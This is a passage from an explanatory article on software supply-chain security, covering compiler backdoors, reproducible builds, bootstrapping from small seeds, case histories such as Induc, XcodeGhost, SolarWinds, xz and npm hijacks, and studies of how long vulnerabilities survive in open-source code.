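Even a difference in time stamps between the files can matter, because a backdoor could run only if the stored time met some condition. Making the files identical is usually easier than proving that the program never acts on a difference.

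A whole Linux distribution is harder to reproduce than a single program. Wheeler says distributors update the compiler several times while preparing a release, but avoid recompiling everything each time because that would make new faults harder to trace. One release can therefore contain packages built with several compiler versions, including versions that customers never received. Practice has improved since 2009. The Reproducible Builds project collects methods for removing details that make builds differ, and it developed a tool, diffoscope, for examining the differences that remain. According to Wheeler, outsiders can now rebuild and check the complete image of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system. Telegram offers reproducible builds of its messaging apps, but the iPhone version is difficult to check because Apple encrypts even free apps.

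Reproducible builds alone do not detect a trusting-trust attack. If a thousand people rebuild a program with the same backdoored compiler, they all get the same backdoored binary. Reproducible builds can detect tampering with one company's build machine, because the company's binary will then differ from everyone else's. To expose a backdoored compiler, at least one person has to rebuild the program with a different compiler.

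### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach, called bootstrapping from a seed, avoids relying on an existing compiler. The builder starts with a binary small enough for a person to read completely and uses it to build slightly more capable tools, until one of them can compile a modern compiler.

Guix, a Linux distribution, starts from a seed of 357 bytes. *Trusting trust - building Nix from a manually verified seed*, by the defence company Helsing, describes a similar chain for Nix, a program that builds and installs other software. That chain's seed, hex0, is 256 bytes long. The first 84 bytes are headers that Linux needs to load the program, and the other 172 are instructions.

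Hex0 only reads pairs of characters such as `7f 45 4c 46` and writes out the bytes they stand for, so a programmer can write a binary as text, with a comment next to each byte. The seed's own source code is in this form, and when hex0 processes that text, it produces an exact copy of itself. It then builds hex1, which lets programmers name positions in a program instead of counting bytes. Further steps produce a simple assembler, a tiny C compiler, a compiler for a larger part of C called M2-Planet, and eventually GCC.

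Helsing reports 121 checks on the seed, none of which failed. Its reviewers also examined the early tools' requests to the operating system and found no use of the network. They compared each early tool with two other versions of the same program written in different notations. They found small faults, including tools that do not detect when an input file is missing and an instruction with a slightly wrong name. This is a company's account of its own audit, but the seed is short enough for a sceptic to repeat the most important part of the audit.

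The chain is not yet complete, because it runs inside a copy of Nix that an inherited compiler built, and a backdoor in that copy could interfere with everything it builds. Helsing says the remedy is to rebuild Nix with the audited tools and compare the result with the original copy. Another project that Wheeler lists, by Laurent Huberdeau in January 2026, builds a C toolchain starting from the Unix shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Several independent versions of the shell exist, so a builder could try more than one.

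A small seed also doesn't reduce the amount of source code that someone has to check at each later step. A person can read 256 bytes in an afternoon, but GCC is still enormous. Someone also has to check the source code of every compiler in Go's chain, where each is built with an earlier release. Cox argues that this chain prevents a backdoor from hiding only in binaries. That is true for someone who repeats the chain from the start, but someone who downloads last year's Go binary to build this year's version is trusting the download.

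Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack on chains like these. An attacker adds a self-reproducing backdoor to the source code of one release and removes it from the next. If the infected release compiles its successor, the backdoor survives in the new binary, while the source code of the releases before and after it looks clean. To find the backdoor, reviewers must read every version in between or run diverse double-compiling on each release.

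### What can still go wrong

Diverse double-compiling tests whether a binary corresponds to its source code, so it does not detect malicious source code or a legitimate feature that users would object to. In 2016, people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. Wheeler notes that his test would not usually detect such a feature. It also would not have detected the backdoor discovered in the compression software xz in 2024, because that backdoor was in the files that distributions compiled.

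An attacker could also put the same backdoor in A and T. Both copies would have to recognise s and change the result in exactly the same way, or the binaries would differ. The defender has an unusual advantage because they can choose T after the attacker has finished. T can be decades old, or a slow compiler that the defender wrote privately for this purpose. The advantage shrinks if the choice is predictable or if the compilers share a history. One of Schneier's readers asked what would happen if both had been built with a common ancestor, which is quite common. Wheeler advises preferring a T that no version of A has ever compiled.

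The operating system could also interfere by showing the tester a clean copy of the compiler while running a backdoored one. To prevent this, the tester can shut the machine down and read its disk from a different computer, or treat the operating system as part of the compiler and test them together. The second method requires the complete source code for both.

Someone who has carefully tested all their software is, for now, still trusting the processor that ran the tests. The method for checking compilers could in principle be used on chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. Real chips have small defects, so even untampered copies differ slightly, and passing one chip doesn't prove that the next one from the same factory is safe. Designers often aren't allowed to see the full layout, because other companies own parts of it. In 2016, researchers at the University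 of Michigan demonstrated A2, a sabotaged processor whose hidden circuit a single factory employee could plant. X-ray methods developed since then may eventually let designers check a finished chip without destroying it.

### Who runs these tests?

In 2004, before Wheeler's first trial, a contributor to GCC's mailing list wrote that they knew of no ongoing effort to check the compiler in this way. Another replied, "I guess we all sorta hope someone else is doing it".

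Wheeler suggested that government agencies or other trusted organisations test important compilers and publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of each binary that passes. Ordinary users would only have to compare fingerprints instead of running the test themselves, and those who distrusted one organisation could ask another. Anyone can test open-source software, but the maker of closed software would have to give someone the source code.

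As far as Wheeler knows, the first public use of diverse double-compiling by someone other than him was on GNU Mes, a small C compiler designed for bootstrapping Guix. Its developers built it on Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got identical binaries each time. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, because three of the builds used versions of the same compiler and the systems shared many components.

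The others who do such work mostly make tools for programmers or have unusually demanding customers. Go's developers published programs for rebuilding and checking their compiler, and used them to verify one copy distributed with Ubuntu, without running Ubuntu. Helsing cites British and German security rules that require suppliers to trace where their software came from.

Cox wrote in 2023 that "approximately no one" else checks that the binaries of an open-source operating system match its source code. He added that attackers have much easier ways into the software supply chain than Thompson's.

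## Have attackers hidden code in real software supply chains?

Attackers have hidden code in software supply chains many times, and some of that code reached millions of people. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or tools they get from someone else, as the Pentagon got Multics from Honeywell. The known attack that most resembles Thompson's did little except copy itself. Another attack gave spies access to companies and government agencies without altering the compiler.

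### A virus inside Delphi

Delphi is a programming environment for Windows that was especially popular in Russia and Brazil. It first compiles each source file into an intermediate file, then joins these files into a finished program. Kaspersky (2009) explained that almost every Delphi project uses a standard intermediate file called SysConst. A virus named Induc replaced that file.

When someone ran an infected program, the virus looked for Delphi on their computer. If it found one of four older versions, it added itself to a copy of the source code for SysConst, had Delphi compile the copy, and then deleted the altered source. From then on, every program compiled on that computer contained the virus and could infect the next developer who ran it.

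Programmers who reviewed their own source code would have found nothing wrong. But the altered intermediate file stayed on the disk, and anyone who compared it with the same file from a fresh installation of Delphi could have seen the difference.

A bug in the virus exposed it. Infected programs crashed on computers where removing or upgrading Delphi had left faulty settings behind, and people on a Russian programming forum began asking about the error. The programmer Aleksandr Alekseev identified the virus on 12 August 2009 and sent samples to antivirus companies. In EurekaLog's *Check your Delphi's installation* (2009), he reports that Symantec replied that the sample contained no malicious code.

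Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, from Kaspersky's research site, claims that the virus went undetected for more than a year, but the oldest infected files it mentions date from November or December 2008, which suggests about nine months. iTnews' *Virus discovered deep in Delphi programming language* reported that the security company Sophos had received more than 3,000 different infected programs. Kaspersky also found the virus in Brazilian programs for stealing bank details, whose developers had apparently compiled them with infected copies of Delphi.

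One infected program, the messaging application QIP, checked at startup whether anyone had changed its file. The virus had entered during compilation, before QIP's makers calculated the fingerprint for this check. QIP therefore accepted the infected file and stopped working properly if an antivirus program removed the virus.

Induc did not steal anything or contact anyone. Securelist argued that this was why scanners had missed it, and that a version with a criminal purpose would have been caught much sooner. That may be true of ordinary crime, where the attacker wants to use every infected machine, but the argument is less convincing for an attacker willing to leave most of them alone.

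### Altered copies of Xcode

In 2015 the installer for Xcode, Apple's official program for building iPhone apps, was nearly three gigabytes. Downloading it from Apple's servers could be very slow in China, so some developers got copies elsewhere. Someone put altered copies on a file-sharing service run by the Chinese company Baidu and posted links on developer forums. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, all the versions from 6.1 to 6.4 that its researchers downloaded from the service were infected.

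The altered copies of Xcode contained an extra file of compiled code and a changed setting that added this code to every app they built. The developers' own source code was clean, and Xcode's ordinary windows did not show the addition, though the detailed log of each build did. Apple's reviewers approved the infected apps, probably because the hidden code did little to attract attention. The code collected details such as the app's name, the type of device and the user's country, and sent them to the attackers' server.

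Apple signs Xcode, so a signature check could have warned developers about the altered installers. When Palo Alto Networks ran one, it showed the added files. Developers who used these copies had evidently not run the check or had ignored the result.

Chinese developers disclosed the attack on the social network Weibo in September 2015, about six months after the altered copies began to spread. Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* cites one security company that listed 344 infected apps and a research group that claimed 3,418. Apple's internal emails, which became public in 2021 during its court case against the games company Epic, give a better figure. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* quotes an Apple manager who counted 128 million customers and more than 2,500 affected apps, including WeChat.

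Those customers had downloaded an infected app but were not necessarily harmed. Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the code maliciously. Palo Alto Networks first reported that the code could trick users into typing their passwords. It then corrected the report, saying the existing version couldn't do this but could have with a few changed lines.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, had presented an attack on Xcode at a conference in 2012, and the news site The Intercept reported on their presentation on 10 March 2015. The altered copies of Xcode began to spread that month. The timing is suggestive, but it is not evidence that the attackers got the idea from the article.

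### SolarWinds and its valid signature

SolarWinds makes Orion, which companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Attackers first broke into its development systems on 4 September 2019, according to the company's account (Krebs on Security, 2021), and soon began testing whether they could insert code into Orion. They later installed a program, now called Sunspot, on a build server, which compiles the software for release.

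CrowdStrike, one of the security companies that investigated, analyzed the malware in *SUNSPOT*. Sunspot checked every second whether the server was compiling Orion. If so, it replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, waited for the compiler to finish, and put the original back. It made the swap only if the original was exactly the version the attackers expected, probably because a mismatch could have broken the build and led the developers to investigate.

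A reviewer who read the stored source code before or after the build would have seen the correct file. Thompson's compiler had a similar effect because it added lines to the text in memory and left the file on disk unchanged. Like Thompson's compiler, Sunspot was fragile. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited that one file, the check would have failed and releases would have been clean until the attackers updated Sunspot.

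The backdoored SolarWinds updates had valid signatures from the company. To sign a file, a publisher calculates a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and uses a secret key to produce a signature from the hash. The customer's computer recalculates the hash from the file it received and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches. If anyone has changed even one bit of the file since it was signed, the check fails.

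A valid signature therefore proves that someone with access to the key signed this exact file, but not that the file matches the source code that reviewers read, or that the signer knew what was in it. SolarWinds signed Orion after compiling it, when *f* already contained the backdoor. The check on each customer's computer correctly confirmed that the file had not changed since it was signed.

The Hacker News (2021) reported evidence that the attackers had also compromised SolarWinds' signing systems. They would not have needed to steal the signing key, because the company's normal release process signed the backdoor. A reproducible build could have revealed that the released binary did not match the stored source code, but only to someone with access to both, and Orion's source code was not public.

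As many as 18,000 customers received the tampered updates, according to Vumetric's *'Sunspot' Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product* (2021). SecurityWeek reported that the attackers sent further tools to only a few hundred of them. The other customers had little to notice, which helps explain why the backdoor lasted so long. The attackers also removed Sunspot from the build server about six months before anyone knew it had been there.

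The security company FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. The attackers had first entered SolarWinds fifteen months earlier. SC Media reported that SolarWinds had already received two customer support inquiries that, in hindsight, seemed related to the attack.

### The new maintainer of xz

The attackers at SolarWinds broke in. With xz Utils, a set of open-source tools for compressing files, the maintainer gave the attacker access.

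Lasse Collin ran the xz project unpaid in his spare time. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him a small, harmless change, followed by more that also seem to have been harmless. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from public messages. In the spring of 2022, the project's mailing list began receiving complaints about slow progress under two new names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens. Collin answered that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was a hobby. Ens wrote that he was sorry to hear it, and asked why Collin didn't hand over part of the work to someone else. About a week later, Collin described Jia Tan as practically a co-maintainer already.

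By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change xz's source code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release. They also had Google's free fuzzing service send them any bugs it found in the project.

Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. The evidence is circumstantial, but the pattern repeated in March 2024, when more addresses with no other history were used to urge the Linux distribution Debian to adopt the backdoored version.

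The backdoor depended on a difference between two forms in which open-source projects publish their code. Developers keep the code, with a record of every change, in a public *repository*. For each release, a maintainer also packs the files into an *archive*, usually with extra scripts that make the software easier to compile. Many Linux distributions compiled xz from the archive.

Jia Tan split the backdoor between the repository and the archive. The repository contained most of it, disguised as compressed test files. A compression library needs strange and damaged files for its tests, and the project's documentation had long said that many of its test files were made by hand and had no readable source. The archive contained an altered script that extracted the hidden code and added it to the library during compilation. The repository lacked this script, so compiling its version produced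 a clean library. A reviewer who compared the two would have found the script, but archives routinely contain extra scripts of that kind.

Checking the archives' signatures would not have exposed the backdoor either. On the day of the disclosure, Liguori (2024) pointed out on a security mailing list that the attacker clearly had the signing key. Jia Tan could therefore sign the backdoored archives directly, whereas the SolarWinds attackers had relied on the company to sign their code unknowingly.

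The backdoor targeted sshd, the program that lets people log in to Linux machines over a network. sshd does not normally use the xz library, but several distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library. On those systems, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands without logging in.

Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins on his Debian machines were using unusual amounts of processor time. He also saw errors from valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored version of the liblzma library and 0.3 seconds without it. The delay came from the backdoor searching through memory each time the SSH server, sshd, started. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy, then found that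 the xz project's own releases contained the backdoor.

Freund pointed out that he was not a security researcher. The backdoor's author had tried to evade security researchers, in part by making the hidden code stay inactive when it detected certain debugging tools. Jia Tan had also seen the valgrind errors, and published a second version to stop them, with an innocent explanation for the changed test files.

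Freund publicly warned of the backdoor on 29 March 2024, less than five weeks after the first backdoored release on 24 February. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Debian and Fedora, so few ordinary users had it. The campaign to gain control of the project had taken more than two years.

The Intercept (2024) wrote that Freund had averted a large-scale security catastrophe. The backdoor certainly could have caused one, but the developers of the software that connected sshd to the xz library had already removed the link in their newest code, for unrelated reasons. As Cox notes, that change would apparently have defeated the attack on systems that adopted it, and Jia Tan may have been rushing to get the backdoor into use first.

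Others may have tried the same approach. In April 2024, two open-source foundations warned of a credible but failed attempt to take over a project (Openwall, 2024).

### Hijacked packages

Programmers now build much of their software from packages they download from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package can run code as soon as someone installs it, so an attacker who can publish a new version of a popular package may need only minutes to run code on other people's computers.

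In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of axios, a widely used JavaScript package for exchanging data with web servers. The lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, wrote in a post-mortem quoted by Solar Designer (2026) that the attackers had taken over his computer after deceiving him with impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting. The malicious versions brought in another package, which installed a program for controlling the user's computer remotely.

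According to Saayman's timeline in VPNCentral's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says*, the first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March, and both versions were gone by 03:15. Outsiders had noticed the attack and posted public warnings, but according to Datadog Security Labs, the attackers also controlled Saayman's account on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, and deleted the warnings.

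Six weeks later, other attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which draws on the project's post-mortem. They didn't need a maintainer's password, because they could get their code to run in the project's automated systems by proposing a change. The code then contaminated files that the genuine release process later used. An outside researcher caught the attack within about 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*.

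The TanStack packages had valid *provenance*, a signed record of the repository and process that produced a file. This is better evidence than an ordinary signature because it connects the file to a particular build. SLSA (2026), a project that develops standards for such records, noted that the records on all 84 packages named the correct repository and workflow. But the attackers' code had run inside that workflow, stolen the temporary credential that identifies it to npm, and published the packages directly, bypassing TanStack's own rules for when to publish. The records did not show that the attackers' code had run in the workflow.

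A provenance record can also mislead people about who published a package. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that npm identified a project's repository by its name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim the old name and publish new versions of the package with valid records. npm did not check the permanent number that GitHub gave every repository, which would have exposed the switch. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has fixed the flaw. Nobody knows whether attackers used it.

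Some recent registry attacks spread by themselves. In August 2026, Microsoft described a worm in more than 400 npm packages. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes how such a worm steals publishing credentials from the computer of a developer who installs it, then uses them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. The two billion in the title of *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) is how often people normally install those packages in a month, not how many people installed the worm.

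Researchers often detect these attacks quickly because each infected version is a public upload. In October 2026, they found a malicious release from the AI infrastructure company Tensorlake about 11 minutes after it appeared, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026). But attackers can design packages to pass scanners. Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers* describes packages whose harmful code stayed locked when a scanner examined them in isolation. The campaign had run for more than two months when researchers published their findings in December, although each package had at most a few hundred downloads.

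### Does anyone need Thompson's method?

Thompson's backdoor survived recompiling from clean source code and copied itself into each new compiler. Some later attacks had one of these properties, but only Induc had something like both.

| Attack | Where the attackers made the change | Does recompiling from clean source code with the same setup remove it? | Does it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's compiler | The compiler | No | Yes, when the compiler compiles itself |
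| Induc | A standard file in Delphi | No | Yes, through the programs Delphi produces |
| XcodeGhost | Xcode | No | No |
| SolarWinds | The build server | No, while Sunspot is running | No |
| xz Utils | Test files and the release archive | Yes, using the repository's build script | No |
| npm worms | Published packages | Yes, but the attackers may still have the credentials | Yes, through stolen credentials |

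Induc was easier to remove than Thompson's backdoor. Delphi's users received the compiler as a finished binary and did not rebuild it, so reinstalling Delphi removed Induc, though running an infected program could reinfect it. The attackers behind XcodeGhost controlled a tool that builds other people's software, as Thompson's attack requires. They had no reason to make their code survive a rebuild of Xcode, because Xcode's users never rebuild it either.

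"No one needs Ken's backdoor", Cox wrote in 2023, because attackers have far easier ways into the supply chain. The record largely supports his claim that the backdoor is unnecessary. None of these attackers used a compiler that reinfects itself, and most achieved what they apparently wanted. Even a few hours of access to axios gave the attackers a chance to install their own software on developers' machines.

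The other ways are not all easier than Thompson's if one counts the work of getting the code to users. Posting links to altered copies of Xcode was easy, but Jia Tan worked patiently for two years, and the SolarWinds attack took months of preparation. Thompson's program was short, and his victims came and took it themselves. For most attackers, the hard part is getting their code to a place from which other people will install it. A self-reproducing compiler doesn't help with that and only makes the backdoor last longer afterwards.

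Shortly before the xz backdoor came to light, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a joint maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. That role could have mattered to an attacker with long-term plans. Cox commented that this was not yet at the level of Thompson's attack, but would have been a step closer.

Cox also said in 2023 that, considering how carelessly people download code from strangers, there were "far fewer problems than you would expect". That claim has become harder to defend. Palo Alto Networks describes new attacks on npm packages in April, May and June 2026.

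The table includes only attacks that somebody found, plus the one Thompson described himself. A crash exposed Induc and a half-second delay exposed xz, and a more careful programmer might have avoided both. These cases are therefore good evidence that attackers can succeed without Thompson's method, but much weaker evidence that nobody has used it.

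## How long do accidental flaws survive in widely used software?

Accidental vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software last about four years on average before someone fixes them. By comparison, the xz backdoor lasted less than five weeks, and Induc about nine months.

The four-year figure comes from Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They studied 11 projects written mainly in C or C++, using vulnerabilities from the CVE list, a public, numbered catalogue of known vulnerabilities. They matched 5,914 vulnerabilities to the changes that fixed them, and could estimate a lifetime for 5,436 of them. The table shows six of the projects.

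| Project | What it is | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | The code behind Google's Chrome browser | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| Firefox | A web browser | 3.7 years | 3.0 years |
| Linux kernel | The core of the Linux operating system | 4.7 years | 3.7 years |
| OpenSSL | A library for encrypting network traffic | 7.1 years | 6.9 years |
| PHP | A programming language for websites | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
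| tcpdump | A tool for recording network traffic | 8.7 years | 8.9 years |
| All 11 projects | | 4.1 years | 3.0 years |

These lifetimes end when the developers repair the code, not when users install the update.

Most of a vulnerability's lifetime seems to pass before the public hears of it. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) measured only the period from the first public sign of a vulnerability to the last change that mentions it. The median was 34 days, excluding cases that took more than a year.

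### How researchers date a mistake

Developers rarely record when they introduce an accidental flaw, because they don't notice it. But a project's repository records every change, called a *commit*, with its date. The standard command `git blame` shows which commit last changed each line. To find when a flaw was introduced, researchers trace the lines that its fix altered back to earlier commits.

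Suppose a fix rewrites five lines, of which one dates from 2012, three from 2015 and one from 2018. The mistake could have entered at any of these points. Alexopoulos and colleagues average the dates, giving more weight to commits that account for more of the lines:

estimated date = Σ(*b*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ) / Σ*b*ᵢ

Here *d*ᵢ is the date of a commit and *b*ᵢ is the number of lines traced to it. The estimate is (2012 + 3 × 2015 + 2018) / 5 = 2015. Some fixes only add code, as when a programmer adds the missing length check to the cash machine. With no faulty line to trace, the researchers trace the lines on either side of the addition.

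In a test on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already worked out, this method overestimated the mean lifetime by 117 days, while an earlier method that always took the most recent date underestimated it by 347. The errors for single vulnerabilities were much larger, with a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so the method is useful for averages over many vulnerabilities but unreliable for any particular one.

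A flaw's estimated age can depend heavily on the rule used to date it. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, used the most recent date as their main estimate and the earliest as a check. In one case, the developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, fixed a flaw by deleting a 64-line function. Sixty-three of the lines were a few months old, and the other was more than eight years old.

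Both studies measured Firefox. Shi and colleagues found a median lifetime of 308 days, less than a third of the three years in the table. Besides using the most recent date, they measured lifetimes from the first public release containing the flaw and treated all code from before Firefox 4.0 as if it dated from that release in 2011. These choices probably explain most of the difference.

### Why the mean and the median differ

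Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, used developers' notes instead of tracing lines of code. When Linux kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" tag that names the commit that caused it. Qu collected 125,183 pairs of fixes and the commits they named, covering bugs of all kinds, not just vulnerabilities. The mean lifetime was 2.1 years, but the median was 0.7 years.

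A few very old bugs can raise the mean without moving the median. If nine bugs last six months and a tenth lasts 20 years, the median is six months and the mean is almost two and a half years. In Qu's data, 13.5% of the bugs lasted more than five years and 4.2% more than ten. The median better describes a typical bug, while the mean is more affected by the old ones that have given attackers the most time.

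Alexopoulos and colleagues found that their vulnerabilities roughly follow an exponential distribution, the pattern of radioactive decay:

*f*(*x*) = (1/μ) × e^(−*x*/μ)

Here *x* is the lifetime and μ is the mean, 1,501 days. The median of such a distribution is μ × ln 2, or 1,041 days, close to the observed 1,078. In an exponential distribution, a vulnerability's age doesn't affect its chance of discovery. With this mean, about 22% of the remaining vulnerabilities would be found and fixed each year, whether they were one year old or ten. The fit is good up to about 5,000 days. Beyond that, much of the code isn't old enough to contain such old flaws.

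The lifetimes of Qu's bugs are more skewed than an exponential distribution. With a mean of 2.1 years, an exponential distribution would have a median of about 1.5 years, twice what Qu found. This is probably because developers catch many ordinary mistakes soon after making them, often before a release. Such bugs tend not to receive CVE numbers, and only 158 of Qu's records had one. The 2.1-year mean therefore does not contradict the 4.7 years for kernel vulnerabilities in the table.

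The two studies also disagree about whether some kinds of flaw last longer. Qu reports a mean of 5.1 years for race conditions, in which the result depends on the exact timing of events, and 2.2 years for attempts to use an empty memory address. Alexopoulos and colleagues found differences between types when they pooled all their projects, but no statistically significant ones within Linux, Chromium or Firefox. The pooled differences arose because some types were more common in projects where every type lasted longer. Differences between parts of the kernel could have a similar effect in Qu's data, since bugs in some networking code last far longer than those in graphics code. Qu also classified bugs by searching developers' descriptions for keywords, which leaves many bugs unclassified.

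### The flaws nobody has found

Researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after someone has found it, so their data underrepresents the flaws that last longest.

Suppose programmers introduce 100 flaws into a program in 2000. People find and fix 60 of them after one year, 20 after five years and 20 after fifteen. The true mean lifetime is (60 × 1 + 20 × 5 + 20 × 15) / 100 = 4.6 years, but the mean that researchers calculate depends on when they collect their data.

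| Year of the study | Flaws found so far | Mean lifetime of those flaws | Share that took one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 60 | 1.0 year | 100% |
| 2010 | 80 | 2.0 years | 75% |
| 2020 | 100 | 4.6 years | 60% |

A study in 2010 would report less than half the true mean lifetime. Suppose the programmers had added another 100 flaws of the same kind in 2007. The study would find a mean of one year for the newer group and two years for the older one. People would seem to have become twice as fast at finding flaws, although their speed had not changed.

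This makes some of Qu's most striking numbers hard to interpret. Bugs introduced in 2010 lasted 9.9 years on average, and those introduced in 2022 only 0.8. Qu warns that the 2022 bugs have not had time to last as long, and suggests comparing the share found within one year instead, which rose from 0% to 69%. But that share also falls as longer-lived bugs from the same year are found, as the last column of the table shows. The 0% for 2010 is also suspicious, because a bug introduced that year and fixed within a year would appear in the data only if the developer had used the tag, and probably few did so that early. Some of the improvement may be real, since kernel developers now have much better testing tools, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

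Qu first looked only at fixes made in 2025, which gave a mean lifetime of 2.8 years, and concluded that this sample contained too many very old bugs. The full history contains too few, because it begins in April 2005. A fix from 2008, for example, can't be matched to a bug more than about three years old. The longest lifetime Qu found, 20.7 years, is about as long as the record allows.

Medical researchers have a related problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Survival analysis keeps those patients in the calculation for as long as researchers observed them. At each time *t*ₖ when somebody dies, it divides the number of deaths, *d*ₖ, by the number of patients still under observation, *n*ₖ. The estimated chance of surviving beyond time *t* is the product of the shares who survived each step:

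*S*(*t*) = Π(1 − *d*ₖ/*n*ₖ), for all *t*ₖ ≤ *t*

In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), Przymus, Weiner and colleagues applied this method to 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities and found a median of 5.4 years from introduction to fix. The method can account for vulnerabilities that are known but not yet fixed, but not for undiscovered ones, because they aren't in the data.

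The 5.4-year figure is also not directly comparable with the kernel's 3.7-year median in the first table, because the 2026 study counted a vulnerability once for each Linux version it affected. Old flaws tend to affect more versions, so the study counted them more times.

The median time a flaw survived before repair ranged from 3.0 years in the newest of six long-supported branches of the Linux kernel to 7.3 years in the oldest. Przymus and colleagues conclude that developers fix newer kernels sooner, but part of the difference is probably due to the age of the code. The oldest branch split off in 2019 and consists mostly of code written before then, so a flaw repaired there in 2024 was usually at least five years old.

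They also found almost no relationship between a vulnerability's official severity and the time to its repair. Vulnerabilities rated critical even had a longer median lifetime than those rated low. People can only rate a vulnerability after finding it, so the rating can't shorten the years before that, and these results don't necessarily show negligence.

### Does software get safer with age?

If people fix flaws faster than they add new ones, old software should gradually run out of them. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla doubted that this was happening. The available data could not rule out that people kept finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years.

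Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, looked for a decline in vulnerability reports for OpenBSD, following 15 versions over seven and a half years. In the last version, 61% of the lines of code predated the first version studied and had not changed since. Ozment and Schechter traced 62% of the reported vulnerabilities to the same early period, so the old code had roughly its proportional share. They found strong statistical evidence that people reported fewer vulnerabilities in the old code over time. Reports would fall if fewer vulnerabilities remained, but also if people lost interest in looking for them.

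Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, with 263 vulnerabilities. The number of vulnerabilities per million lines of code fell almost continuously from release to release, but in newly written code it rose and fell without clear improvement. This suggests that OpenBSD became safer mainly because people repaired old code, while developers kept making mistakes in new code.

The fall in OpenBSD's overall rate is probably real, but the figures exaggerate it. They count only vulnerabilities found by the end of the study, and people had more than 20 years to search the earliest release but only months to search the latest. The study notes that the most recent releases may contain more vulnerabilities than its figures suggest.

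A short vulnerability lifetime does not mean a program is safe. In the same study, Firefox's vulnerabilities had shorter lifetimes than OpenBSD's, but Firefox had almost ten times as many per line of code. People may also have searched harder for vulnerabilities in Firefox, because far more people use it.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the mean age of the vulnerabilities developers fix rose by about 43 days a year across the projects they studied. They think developers are probably adding vulnerabilities about as fast as they remove them, while the code as a whole gets older. If developers were instead making fewer new mistakes and working through a backlog of old ones, young vulnerabilities should become rarer among the repairs and the distribution of ages should change shape, but it remained exponential.

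Vulnerable code was younger on average than the rest of the code, and in Chromium the gap was growing. Some old parts of these projects may therefore have few vulnerabilities left, unless nobody was searching them properly. The study describes this second explanation as unlikely, but its data end before AI systems began finding flaws in old, heavily studied code.

In *Open Source, Open Threats?*, Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025) found that vulnerability lifetimes rose more steeply in packages from public registries such as npm and PyPI. The mean time from the first vulnerable release to the first repaired one grew from 1,056 days to 1,956 between 2017 and 2024. They suggest that security may be declining, but some of this increase would have occurred even if security had stayed the same, because the registries were getting older. A package first published in 2015 could have a five-year-old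 vulnerability in 2024 but not in 2017.

### How long secret zero-days stayed secret

The CVE list also doesn't record when someone finds a vulnerability and keeps it secret. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research organisation, published *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a rare study of such secrets. Their data covered more than 200 zero-day exploits, or working methods of attack, which dated from 2002 to 2016 and came from a private group that had found or acquired them.

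An exploit and its vulnerability had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the first private discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the collection studied.

The low rediscovery rate mattered to governments that hold zero-days for spying, because keeping a vulnerability secret does less harm to the public if rivals are unlikely to find it. But the figure is better read as a minimum, since outsiders who found one of these vulnerabilities and also kept quiet would not have appeared in the data. The collection also came from one group, whose vulnerabilities may have been unusually hard for others to find.

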